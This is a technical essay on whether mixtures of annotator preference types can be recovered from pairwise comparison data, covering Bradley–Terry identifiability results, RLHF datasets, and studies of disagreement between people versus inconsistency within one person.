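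With two features, we can picture the circle as a clock face. Suppose people at 12 o'clock want detailed replies, people at 6 want brief ones, people at 3 want humour and people at 9 want seriousness. The difference between two replies' features also gives a direction on the clock. If the first reply is much more detailed than the second and slightly funnier, the direction might be 1 o'clock. Everyone within three hours of it, from 10 to 4, chooses the first reply.

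Apart from exact ties, any such half of the clock contains exactly one of two people at opposite hours. A population split evenly between 12 and 6 therefore gives 0.5 on every pair, and so does one split evenly between 3 and 9. The first population disagrees only about detail and the second only about humour, so single comparisons cannot reveal what these people disagree about, even though nobody makes a mistake.

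On a sphere of any dimension, the even part of the density contributes exactly one half to every choice probability, and the odd part contributes the rest. Gautier and Kitamura also show how to build a population from any odd part that fits the data. This population has a core containing no two people with opposite tastes, and anyone outside the core belongs to a group spread evenly over all directions. The core corresponds to the 40 per cent in the worked example, and the evenly spread group to the 60 per cent.

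The ambiguity also arises in unbalanced populations. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients* (Ichimura and Thompson, 1993) proves that it arises whenever the density of tastes is above some positive minimum in every direction. The proof adds a small even function to the density, one that is positive in some directions and negative in others. On the clock, this is like moving a few people from 12 to 3 and the same number from 6 to 9. No choice probability changes, and the new density is still positive because there were already people in every direction.

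### When everyone agrees about one thing

The mixture can be identified if no two people have opposite tastes. Researchers usually guarantee this by assuming that everyone's β lies in the same half of the space of possible weights, which is called the half-space assumption. It holds, for example, if nobody likes paying more.

Suppose half of shoppers would pay up to £2 extra for brand A, and half would pay up to £2 extra for brand B. At equal prices, each brand gets half the sales, as it would if shoppers were indifferent and picked at random. If A then costs £1 more than B, each group still buys its preferred brand and the split stays even, whereas indifferent shoppers would all switch to B. The two groups disagree about brands, but they are not exact opposites because both prefer to pay less. The exact opposite of someone who likes A and low prices would like B and high prices, and by assumption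 there are no such people.

Under this assumption, the density is easy to recover from the odd part. If some people have weights β, nobody has weights −β, so the odd part at β is half the density there. Gautier and Kitamura's formula doubles the odd part wherever it is positive and sets the density to zero elsewhere.

One answer per person is then enough if prices vary from person to person. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Methods for Binary Response Models with Random Coefficients*, explain that in the simplest case, the share of people who buy at a given price is the share willing to pay at least that much. Asking different people about different prices therefore gives the whole distribution of willingness to pay. Finding out whether the spread comes from lasting differences between people or from changes of mood requires asking the same person again. Gu and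 Koenker apply the method to commuters' choice of transport in the Washington DC area, measuring the other influences on the choice relative to the effect of price.

The method needs prices that vary widely, as well as agreement about price. If the two brands' prices never differ by more than £1, the data cannot show whether shoppers would pay £2 or £20 extra for their favourite. Gautier and Kitamura's general result requires features that vary without limit, which excludes yes-or-no features and bounded scales.

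The half-space assumption is most plausible for price. *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models* (2019) shows that if people always value extra money, a higher price cannot make anyone more likely to buy in a yes-or-no choice. The assumption becomes doubtful when people treat a high price as a sign of quality, as they might with wine. It is much harder to justify for features of chatbot replies, since some people like long, formal or funny replies and others dislike them. It is more plausible for factual accuracy, but an annotator who does not check facts gives accuracy no weight, and accuracy would have to vary separately from length and style.

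Researchers can partly check the assumption. Ichimura and Thompson call it "somewhat restrictive", because if everyone likes more of a feature, the share choosing an option must rise steadily as the option gains more of it, and a fall at any point would contradict the assumption. Gautier and Kitamura point out that the assumption also restricts the odd part, which researchers can learn from the data. If each person always makes the same choice when offered the same options, the restriction is that there must be some choice on which everyone agrees. An experimenter could offer two identical products at different prices and see whether everyone takes the cheaper one.

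In all three worked populations, the share choosing the item that the first order ranks higher rises steadily towards 0.7 as the difference between the two items grows without limit. The opposed population therefore passes the first check, although 30 per cent of its members want the opposite. All three fail the second check because the share never reaches 1, but a researcher could not tell from this whether the other 30 per cent of answers come from people with opposite tastes, indifferent people or careless ones. Real surveys always contain some careless answers, so a researcher who found 3 per cent of people choosing the more expensive of two identical products would have to decide whether those choices were deliberate.

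A weaker version of the assumption allows some people to be indifferent and rules out only the reverse order. Applied to data from the opposed population, it implies that 40 per cent of people hold the first order and 60 per cent have no preference. This fits every pair probability exactly, but it is wrong about the 60 per cent, who all have a preference.

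## What the full table of pair probabilities determines

Tastes cancel completely only when they are exact opposites, and most pairs of tastes are not. With many items, there are also far more pair probabilities than unknown shares and scores. For two Bradley–Terry types and at least five items, the full table of pair probabilities almost always determines the types in principle, but this result rests on assumptions that real data rarely meet. When those assumptions fail, the table still rules out some populations.

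### Counting equations and unknowns

A Bradley–Terry type over n items has n − 1 free score gaps, because only differences between scores matter. A mixture of two types has 2n − 1 unknowns, consisting of 2(n − 1) gaps and the share of one type, which determines the share of the other. The table has n(n − 1)/2 probabilities, one for each pair.

| Items | Unknowns for two types | Pair probabilities |
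|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 19 | 45 |

With three or four items, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so almost every two-type mixture belongs to a continuous family of mixtures with the same pair probabilities. With five or more items, there are more equations than unknowns.

The same count applies to any number of types. A mixture of H types over n items has Hn − 1 unknowns, and the table has at least that many entries once n reaches 2H + 1. Three types need at least seven items (20 unknowns, 21 probabilities), and five types need at least eleven (54 unknowns, 55 probabilities).

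Counting equations and unknowns can only rule out identifiability. The equation x² = 4 has one unknown but two solutions. Adding items gives more equations, but these may not help, because the opposed and part-indifferent populations produce the same pair probabilities however many items a researcher adds.

### Two types and five items

Zhang and colleagues proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types over at least five items is generically identifiable from pair probabilities alone, even when the shares are unknown. Except for a set of mixtures of measure zero, the table determines the two types up to swapping their labels.

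The proof turns the table into polynomial equations. With aᵢ = exp(sᵢ), the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing i over j is aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ). Each entry in the table is then a weighted sum of two such fractions, and multiplying by the denominators produces a polynomial equation. Five items give ten equations. The true mixture always solves them, and so does the same mixture with its labels swapped, so the proof must show that there is usually no other solution.

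As the coefficients of a polynomial system vary, the number of solutions stays the same except on a set of measure zero, provided that complex solutions are included and repeated solutions count more than once. A quadratic equation, for example, has two solutions counted this way unless the coefficient of x² is zero. One ordinary example is therefore enough to establish the typical number. Zhang and colleagues chose a mixture in which 30 per cent of people have a-values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the five items, and 70 per cent have 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. They used the algebra program Magma to confirm that this mixture's table of pair probabilities has exactly two solutions, so almost every other table has two as well. If there is no third solution among the complex numbers, there is none among the positive real numbers that can serve as a-values.

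The chosen example must not be a special case that behaves differently from the others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation (1 − tx)x = 0, which has the solutions x = 0 and x = 1/t for every t except zero. At t = 0 the only solution is x = 0, because 1/t goes to infinity as t approaches zero, so testing only that case would lead to the wrong conclusion about the rest. To avoid this, they rewrite their equations in a standard form called a Gröbner basis and check that none of its coefficients becomes zero at the chosen example.

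The result extends to six or more items. Once the first five items have determined the shares and scores, pairing a sixth item with each of the first five gives an equation in two unknowns, the two types' values for the sixth item. Multiplying out and eliminating the product of the unknowns leaves linear equations, which almost always have a single solution.

### What the theorem assumes

To identify the mixture, the researcher needs the exact probability for every pair, the same mix of types answering every pair, and a population with exactly two types whose choices follow the logistic function σ. Identification depends heavily on the assumptions of two types and logistic choices, because a population of people whose choices never vary can reproduce any table that Bradley–Terry types produce.

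A crowd of people who each hold a fixed ranking can reproduce the choice probabilities of one Bradley–Terry person. Each ranking is drawn from the top down, with the next item chosen from those that remain with probability proportional to its a-value. The share of rankings that place i above j is then exactly σ(sᵢ − sⱼ). This is the Plackett–Luce model, which Fang and colleagues list as one derivation of the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing both types in this way gives a population of fixed rankings with the same table as the original mixture, but with many more than two kinds of people.

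The researcher can partly check the assumption of two types. With ten items, a two-type model has to fit 45 probabilities with 19 unknowns, and most populations with more types would not fit. But a good fit does not show that only two types exist, since the crowd of fixed rankings would fit equally well.

### Mixtures that the theorem leaves out

Zhang and colleagues describe two mixtures that the full table of pair probabilities cannot distinguish, an example they credit to earlier work by Oh and Shah and by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins. Both mixtures have two equal groups, and everyone scores every item at zero except two, say tea and coffee on a list of drinks. In the first mixture, one group scores both tea and coffee at ln t, where t > 1, and the other scores both at −ln t. In the second, one group scores tea at ln t and coffee at −ln t, and the other does the reverse. Every pair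 probability is 0.5 in both mixtures. To offer everyone a favourite, a café would need both tea and coffee for the second population, but only one of them and some other drink for the first.

The opposed and part-indifferent populations also belong to the exceptional set. With five items, a two-type mixture has nine free parameters: four score gaps for each type and the mixing weight. If one type's scores must be the reverse of the other's, or if one type must be indifferent, that type's four gaps are no longer free and only five parameters remain. Such mixtures have measure zero because a random draw from the nine-dimensional space lands on a five-dimensional surface with probability zero.

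Zhang and colleagues call such cases pathological and suggest that researchers may reasonably assume they will not occur. That is plausible for the tea and coffee example, which needs an exact 50–50 split, but much less so for indifference, since people's tastes are not random draws from nine dimensions. A respondent who clicks at random to finish a survey chooses each item with probability 0.5, exactly as an indifferent person would, and most surveys have some such respondents. Suppose 90 per cent of respondents share one set of scores and 10 per cent click at random. The table is the same as if 95 per cent held those scores and 5 per cent held the exact reverse, so nobody could tell from it whether the survey included careless respondents or a dissenting minority.

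Knowing the shares in advance can help. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for the case where the researcher already knows the split is 70–30, again for at least five items and almost all scores. That knowledge would also exclude the part-indifferent population, whose split is 40–60, but the researcher would have to learn the split from a source other than the comparisons.

### Estimates near the exceptional set

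Almost any departure from an exact reversal restores identifiability in principle, but a small one helps little in practice. For example, suppose 70 per cent of people rank five items in the order A to E, with a gap of ln 3 between the scores of neighbouring items. The other 30 per cent have the reverse scores, except that they score C higher by 0.1, about a tenth of the gap between neighbours.

Nearly the same pair probabilities arise in a population in which 40 per cent hold the first order and 60 per cent score every item equally except C, which they score 0.028 higher. The six pairs without C have identical probabilities in the two populations, and the four with C differ by between 0.0013 and 0.0016. Even with the best possible weighting of the pairs, a researcher would need more than 100,000 answers for each pair, or over a million in total, for this difference to reach twice its standard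 error. Yet three in ten people in the earlier population want nearly the opposite of what the rest want, while nobody in this one does.

With fewer answers, the estimate can fall near either population, and small changes in the data can move it from one to the other. The types' shares are also hard to estimate when the two types have almost the same scores, because if the scores were identical, any split between the types would give the same table. Zhang and colleagues work only with exact probabilities and leave open whether a manageable number of answers would be enough to recover the types.

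### Three or more types, and richer answers

No equivalent theorem covers three or more Bradley–Terry types. Zhang and colleagues note that their method could in principle handle more types, but they apply it only to two. Fang and colleagues (September 2026) cite the two-type result on a complete table as the state of the art and describe many related questions as open. By the count above, three types need at least seven items, but this doesn't establish whether seven are enough.

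Zhao and Xia prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that pair probabilities cannot make two or more types strictly identifiable, meaning identifiable without exceptions, however many items there are. If each person instead ranks a set of items, the sets must contain at least 2k items for k types to be strictly identifiable. For two types that means rankings of four items, which they prove are enough.

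Most earlier positive results needed such richer answers. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, studied people who rank every item. Two types are then strictly identifiable from four items, and the number of generically identifiable types grows from two for six items to six for eight and 24 for ten.

They also warn against overinterpreting fitted types. Gormley and Murphy fitted four types to voters' rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted them as voting blocs. Four types over five candidates are not strictly identifiable, and the generic identifiability result requires at least six items. A different set of blocs might therefore have fitted the election equally well, even though the data were rankings rather than single comparisons.

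Some studies ask people to choose their favourite from three or more items. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, reports a 2018 proof by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins that choices from pairs and triples strictly identify two types of equal size. Tang extends this result to unequal shares, except on a negligible set. With pairs alone, by contrast, a 50–50 split between opposite types is the worst case.

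| Answers | Types | Items needed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from pairs | 2 or more | Any number | Never strictly identifiable | Zhao and Xia |
| Choices from pairs | 2 | 5 | Generically identifiable | Zhang and colleagues |
| Choices from pairs and triples | 2, equal shares | 3 | Strictly identifiable | Chierichetti and colleagues |
| Choices from sets of two, three and four | 2 | 4 | Strictly identifiable | Zhao and Xia |
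| Full rankings | 2 | 4 | Strictly identifiable | Zhao and colleagues |

### Why AI preference data rarely fit

The theorem requires a complete table of pair probabilities, but the data that developers use to train chatbots contain almost none of it. Fang and colleagues report that HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about how helpful and harmless chatbot replies are, has about 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 replies. A typical reply therefore appears only once, and each compared pair gets one label, which gives an estimate of either 0 or 1 for that pair's probability.

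People compare only replies to the same prompt, so Fang and colleagues describe the comparisons as a graph that splits into separate pieces, one for each prompt. Within one prompt, a researcher would need at least five replies and all ten pairs to identify the mixture. Estimating each pair's probability with a standard error of about 0.005 takes 10,000 labels, so a single prompt would need 100,000, more than half the number in HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback, another dataset, has four replies per prompt, and even an exact table for four replies has only six probabilities for seven unknowns.

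Developers avoid the problem of separate pieces by training one reward model for all prompts, and Fang and colleagues note that a shared scoring function makes the missing comparisons harmless when everybody has the same preferences. A version with several types would score replies by features such as length or politeness, with different weights for each type. This is the random coefficients model again, in which comparisons show only by how much people with some weights outnumber people with the opposite weights. A shared scoring function does not help if some annotators like long replies and others dislike them to the same degree.

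The votes on Chatbot Arena come closer to the theorem's conditions, because the items are the AI models themselves and the same models are compared repeatedly. Fang and colleagues count 136,000 votes on 53 models, which form 1,378 pairs, and a mixture of two types would have 105 unknowns. But the average pair has only about 99 votes, which leaves a standard error of 0.05 on its estimated probability. A two-type fit could also separate two kinds of question instead of two kinds of people, because one model may be better at programming and another at conversation.

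### Ruling out a single type

The table is much better at rejecting simple populations than at identifying complex ones. Write P_AB for the pair probability of A over B. If everyone belongs to one Bradley–Terry type, the odds P_AB/P_BA equal e raised to the power s_A − s_B. Multiply the odds for A over B, B over C and C over A, and the scores cancel, leaving 1. The pair probabilities therefore obey a product rule:

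P_AB × P_BC × P_CA = P_BA × P_CB × P_AC.

If everyone belongs to a single Bradley–Terry type, the chance that three people, each answering one question, together produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A equals the chance that they produce the opposite cycle. In the worked populations, the first chance is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.34 = 0.1224 and the second is 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.66 = 0.1056, so no single Bradley–Terry type can produce this table.

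Establishing this with real answers takes a fairly large sample. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sides is 0.1476, and it is the sum of three log odds. With m answers for a pair whose probability is p, the estimated log odds have a variance of about 1/(m p(1 − p)). For the three pairs together, the variance is about 12.79/m. To have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the rule at the 5 per cent significance level, the true value must be 2.80 standard errors from zero, so

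m = 12.79 × (2.80/0.1476)² ≈ 4,600 answers per pair,

or nearly 14,000 in all. With 1,000 answers per pair, the chance of detection is about 26 per cent. With 100, it is 7 per cent, barely more than the 5 per cent rate of false alarms.

Using more items makes departures from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model easier to detect, because every triple of items has its own product rule. With n items, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of these rules are independent, so three items give one rule and five give six. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows that, with k answers on each pair, the smallest typical departure that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). A hundred times as many items can therefore make up for a hundredth as many answers on each pair, although the total number of answers still rises because there are so many more pairs.

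When the rule fails, decisions can change as well as probabilities. Makur and Singh show that a departure of order 1/√n is enough to make the Bradley–Terry ranking disagree with the Borda ranking, which orders items by their average share of wins.

A violation of the product rule is not enough to identify its cause, since all three worked populations break the rule by the same amount. In the inattentive population, everyone has the same scores and only the logistic curve is wrong. A population that satisfies the rule can still be a mixture. For example, an even split between people with exactly opposite preferences satisfies it.

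Real choices can break much weaker rules. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, re-analyses an experiment in which people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84 per cent of the time and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58 per cent of the time, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61 per cent of the time. If everyone shared one scale, logistic or not, KitKat would beat Fruit Snacks at least 84 per cent of the time. The explanation could be that a chocolate bar and a fruit snack are hard to compare, or that some people want chocolate and others want fruit. Si finds that differences in taste alone explain the experiment's results well, but these three percentages are compatible with either explanation.

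### Limits on the shares

If everyone always chooses according to a fixed strict order, the table limits how common each order can be. Three items have six possible orders, which form three opposite pairs: ABC and CBA, ACB and BCA, and BAC and CAB.

The pair probabilities determine how much more common each order is than its reverse. People with the order ABC prefer A to B and B to C, people with CBA have neither preference, and everyone else has exactly one. The sum P_AB + P_BC therefore equals 1 plus the share of ABC minus the share of CBA. In the worked table this sum is 1.20, so ABC is 20 percentage points more common than CBA in every mixture that fits it. The same argument gives ACB a lead of 0.66 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.06 over BCA, and BAC a lead of 0.40 + 0.66 − 1 = 0.06 over CAB.

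These three leads account for 32 per cent of people. The other 68 per cent must consist of equal numbers of people with opposite orders, 34 per cent on each side. Their preferences cancel in every pairwise comparison, so the table does not show how they divide among the three pairs of opposite orders. If none of them hold ABC or CBA, 20 per cent of the population hold ABC and nobody holds CBA. If all of them do, the shares are 54 and 34 per cent. The true shares can lie anywhere between these extremes, but ABC's share is always 20 points larger, so CBA can be common only if ABC is too.

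The snack data give narrower ranges. The order KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks must have a share between 42 and 58 per cent, and its reverse a share between 0 and 16 per cent. Si's example of a population that fits the data has shares of 58 and 16 per cent, so it is as divided as possible between these two orders.

The width of the ranges depends on how much people agree. If the pair probabilities were 0.95 for A over B, 0.95 for B over C and 0.97 for A over C, between 90 and 93 per cent of people would hold the order ABC and at most 3 per cent the reverse. The ranges can also shrink to single values when majority preferences form a cycle. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, each majority leads by a third of the population. These leads add up to 100 per cent, so the population must consist of three equal groups with the orders ABC, BCA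 and CAB.

Some tables fit no population of this kind. Si shows that for three items, a mixture of strict orders can explain a table only if P_AB + P_BC + P_CA lies between 1 and 2. Probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A sum to 2.2, so no mixture of strict orders can produce them. No mixture of Bradley–Terry types can either, because a mixture of strict orders can reproduce each type's pair probabilities. Such a table must have another explanation, such as A and C being unusually hard to compare.

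If some people waver in the Bradley–Terry way or answer at random, the upper limits of the ranges still hold. If a population's share of fixed ABC people exceeded the limit, the replacement would turn it into a population of strict orders that also exceeded the limit, which is impossible. The lower limits do not hold, because nobody in the inattentive population has a fixed order and the share of people who always choose by ABC is therefore zero.

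Adding items increases the number of possible orders much faster than the number of pairs. Five items have 120 strict orders, and therefore 119 free shares, but only ten pair probabilities. If the researcher assumes in advance that there are only two types, both Bradley–Terry, those ten probabilities are enough to identify almost any mixture of them.

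## Disagreement between people and inconsistency within a person

The opposed, part-indifferent and inattentive populations give the same shares on every pair, but they would behave differently if a researcher could ask the same person the same question twice. People in the opposed population would tend to repeat their first answer. In the inattentive population, where everyone has the same tastes and the same chance of clicking at random, knowing someone's first answer would not help predict the second.

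### Asking the same question again

The decided population, in which 60 per cent of people always choose A and 40 per cent always choose B, has the same 60/40 split as the uniform population, in which everyone chooses A with probability 0.6. If everyone forgot the question and was asked it again, the people in the decided population who chose A the first time would all choose it again.

In the uniform population, about 60 people in every 100 choose A again, but they are not all the same people as before. On average, 36 choose A both times, 16 choose B both times and 48 switch.

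Persistent disagreement is a difference between people that would remain if each were asked the same question again. Within-person inconsistency is variation in one person's answers to the same question. The decided population has only persistent disagreement, the uniform population has only inconsistency, and most real populations probably have some of each.

A 60/40 split could come from disagreement between people or from inconsistency within each person. Anonymous single comparisons cannot distinguish the two, because the populations would differ only in how people answered the same question a second time, and the data contain no second answers.

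### Direction, persistent disagreement and hidden ties

Saravanan and colleagues add another possible source of a 60/40 split, which is people who have no preference but must choose anyway. Their model scores a person's true response as +1 for preferring the first item, −1 for preferring the second and 0 for neither. Each person has an average response m, between −1 and 1, and a probability a of having no strict preference. Three numbers then describe the population's response to a question:

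- μ, the average of m over all people, is the overall direction of preference.
- τ, the variance of m between people, measures persistent disagreement.
- α, the average of a, is the share of responses with no strict preference.

If the form has only two buttons, people with no preference choose by tossing a fair coin in the model. The pair probability is then (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are. A pair probability of 0.60 therefore means that μ = 0.20, but it does not determine τ or α.

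The values of α, μ and τ constrain one another. If a person has no preference with probability a, their lean m towards one item satisfies |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging over people gives α ≤ 1 − |μ|, where α and μ are the averages of a and m. Since m² is never larger than |m|, the average of m² is at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² shows that the variance τ of m is at most 1 − α − μ². Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits occurs in some population.

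For a 60/40 split, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ anything from 0 to 0.96 − α. These populations lie at the corners of that region:

| Population | α | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone always has a preference, which is for A 60% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 60% always prefer A and 40% always prefer B | 0 | 0.96 |
| Everyone has no preference 80% of the time and otherwise prefers A | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20% always prefer A and 80% never have a preference | 0.8 | 0.16 |

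The region shrinks as more people agree. If 95 per cent of people choose A, α is at most 0.10 and τ is at most 0.19.

People with no preference may click whichever button is more convenient, which would violate the fair-coin assumption. Suppose half of the respondents have no preference and click the first button 70 per cent of the time, while the other half are evenly divided between the two items. The item on the first button then gets 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60 of the choices, although the real preferences are evenly balanced. If the researcher does not know how people break ties, even the direction μ is no longer identifiable. Showing the items in random order solves this problem, because each item is then equally likely to be on the convenient button.

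Ties can be common when the form allows them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks, 148 (18 per cent) were "about the same". The researchers had used a language model to select the pairs whose replies differed most, so ordinary pairs might produce more ties. If people had been forced to choose one reply, those 148 judgements would have looked like any other preference.

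### Choosing how to respond to disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues consider three ways an AI developer might respond when annotators disagree. The developer can *denoise*, treating the disagreement as error and averaging it away. If τ is large, it makes more sense to *personalize*, giving different people different replies. If α is large, the developer can *query*, asking for more detailed feedback before doing either.

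The developer cannot determine from anonymous answers which response is right. As noted earlier, no test on such data can reliably distinguish two observationally equivalent populations. By the same reasoning, if the right response differs between the two populations, any decision rule's probability of choosing wrongly in one and its probability of choosing wrongly in the other sum to at least 1, no matter how many answers it uses or how many pairs they cover.

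Saravanan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 360 questions. Each of three responses was right for 120 questions, and the same 120 values of μ appeared in each group, so the single answers looked alike across groups. A rule based only on single answers always gave denoising as the response, so by design it was right a third of the time.

Other rules also had between 2 and 64 extra observations per question. One used pairs of answers from the same person, which reveal τ, and could recognise when to personalize but never when to query. Another used answers from a form that allowed ties, which reveal α, and could recognise when to query but never when to personalize. Neither could be right on more than two thirds of the questions. Only a rule with both kinds of data reliably recovered all three responses.

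The simulated people behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the simulation does not show that the method would work with real annotators. The paper's general guarantee also requires far more data, about 20,000 pairs of repeated answers per question to be 95 per cent sure of the right response to all 360 questions. This is a cautious upper bound, and fewer pairs may be enough.

### Two strangers and one person asked twice

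Repeated answers reveal τ because two rates of disagreement are related in a simple way. A person's chance q of choosing A varies from person to person, and its average is the pair probability p.

Ask one person twice. The two answers differ if the person chooses A then B, or B then A, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). Averaged over people, this is 2p − 2E[q²]. Now ask two strangers once each. Their answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p) = 2p − 2p². Subtracting the first rate from the second gives

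2E[q²] − 2p² = 2 Var(q).

A person's average response is m = 2q − 1, so τ = Var(m) = 4 Var(q). Two randomly chosen people therefore disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, by τ/2. The two rates are equal if everyone has the same q. If each person always gives the same answer, all the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

In the example populations, people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, so two people chosen at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

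| Population | Two strangers disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 48% | 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% | 0.21 |
| Part-indifferent | 48% | 0.4 × 37.5% + 0.6 × 50% = 45% | 0.06 |
| Inattentive | 48% | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% | 0 |

Members of the opposed population contradict themselves quite often because they choose their preferred item only three times in four. Their preferences between A and C are stronger, so that pair separates the populations better. Two strangers disagree about A and C 44.9 per cent of the time in all three populations, while one person asked twice gives different answers 18.0 per cent of the time in the opposed population, 37.2 per cent in the part-indifferent one and 44.9 per cent in the inattentive one.

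A modest retest can tell some of these populations apart. If the researcher already knows the pair probability for A over B, asking about 175 people that question twice gives an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the opposed population from the inattentive one at the 5 per cent significance level. Distinguishing the part-indifferent population from the inattentive one takes about 2,200 people, because the rates differ by only three percentage points.

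A retest does not recover the types. As the binomial threshold implies, two answers per person determine the variance of q, but many mixtures fit those answers. Repeats also cannot detect ties when the form has only two buttons, because a person with no preference and a person whose preference changes at random will both give different answers half the time. After the retest, α could still be anything from 0 to 0.75 for the opposed population's answers on A against B.

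### Noise level and strength of preference

Even unlimited repeats cannot separate how strongly a person prefers an item from how erratically they choose. Suppose a person's valuation of each item fluctuates from moment to moment, and let the noise level be the size of the fluctuations. A natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes the chance of choosing i over j

σ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / noise level).

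A person with a score gap of ln 3 and a noise level of 1 chooses i with probability 0.75, and so does a person with a gap of 10 ln 3 and a noise level of 10. The second person cares ten times as much but has ten times the noise, so both would choose i three quarters of the time on average, however many times they repeat the comparison.

The standard formula that Liu and colleagues give for reward models has no separate noise term, which amounts to fixing the noise level at 1. A fitted score gap is therefore the strength of preference divided by the noise level. Suppose two groups of annotators prefer one reply equally strongly, but the second group works in a distracting office, which doubles its noise level. If the first group chooses that reply 90 per cent of the time, the second does so 75 per cent of the time. A model that allowed for different types would give the second group half the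 score gap, as if its preference were half as strong.

Mistaking inconsistency for weak preferences can affect how far training changes a chatbot. Halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling the weight on the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. More erratic annotators lead to smaller estimated reward gaps, so if the developers keep the same weight, the chatbot changes less, just as it would if people had weaker preferences.

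Random clicking is easier to detect than a high noise level. With a high noise level, a large enough score gap still makes the choice nearly certain. Someone who clicks at random 60 per cent of the time, like everyone in the inattentive population, picks the worse item at least 30 per cent of the time, however large the gap. A few questions with obvious answers can therefore identify careless respondents, but they give no information about how strongly the careful ones feel.

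### How often people contradict themselves

Several studies have asked people the same question more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients who needed a kidney transplant and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 82 participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers chose three of these to be uncontroversial and three to divide opinion.

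They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient whom that person chose more often. On the uncontroversial pairs, over 99 per cent of answers favoured the same patient, and average stability was at least 99 per cent. The divisive pairs gave these results:

| Split of all answers | Average stability | Two strangers disagree | One person disagrees with themselves |
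|---|---|---|---|
| 63% to 37% | 85.8% | 47% | about 21% |
| 53% to 47% | 86.4% | 50% | about 20% |
| 72% to 28% | 87.9% | 40% | about 18% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, and the final one assumes 20 answers per person. On each pair, two answers from the same person disagree less than half as often as answers from two different people, so more than half of the disagreement between people is persistent. For the first pair, τ is about 0.5. If every participant had had the same 63 per cent chance of choosing the first patient, average stability would have been only about 64 per cent.

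The uncontroversial pairs also show that few answers were random. A random click picks the unpopular patient half the time, and at most 0.8 per cent of answers did so, so at most 1.6 per cent of answers were random. The researchers had already removed sessions in which people failed an attention check, so careless respondents may be more common in ordinary surveys. Mouse slips were not the main cause of changed answers either, because participants had to confirm each choice or go back, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials.

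Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They did so more often when the patients differed in many ways that favoured different patients, such as one having more dependants and the other more years to gain. This fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person is least consistent when choosing between items with similar scores.

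Chatbot replies may produce more inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of replies again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 cases (68 per cent). Someone who picks their favourite 80 per cent of the time would have the same rate of agreement (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so this result is close to the upper end of Keswani and colleagues' range. Agreement was 73.9 per cent for replies that people had first called much better and 58.6 per cent for those they had called slightly better, but with so few answers this difference could easily be chance. Each person judged replies to their own questions, so the study cannot show how often different people disagree or how much of that disagreement persists.

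Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report inconsistent ratings in two datasets used in research on training chatbots, though they mostly compared ratings of similar items, not identical ones. People rated chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of various requests in PluriHarms, both on scales of up to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7 per cent of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

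The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. The 673 observations came from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of these pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29 per cent of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

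PRISM does contain some identical items. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But Ghafouri and colleagues examined only the 44 identical cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so we cannot tell from them how often people change their ratings. Changes in ratings are also a poor guide to changes in comparisons, since a person who scores everything 20 points higher on a good day may still put the replies in the same order.

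They also found that in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random error that averages out. Part of this difference could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that careless and careful people have the same tastes.

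### Memory, changes of mind and changes of reading

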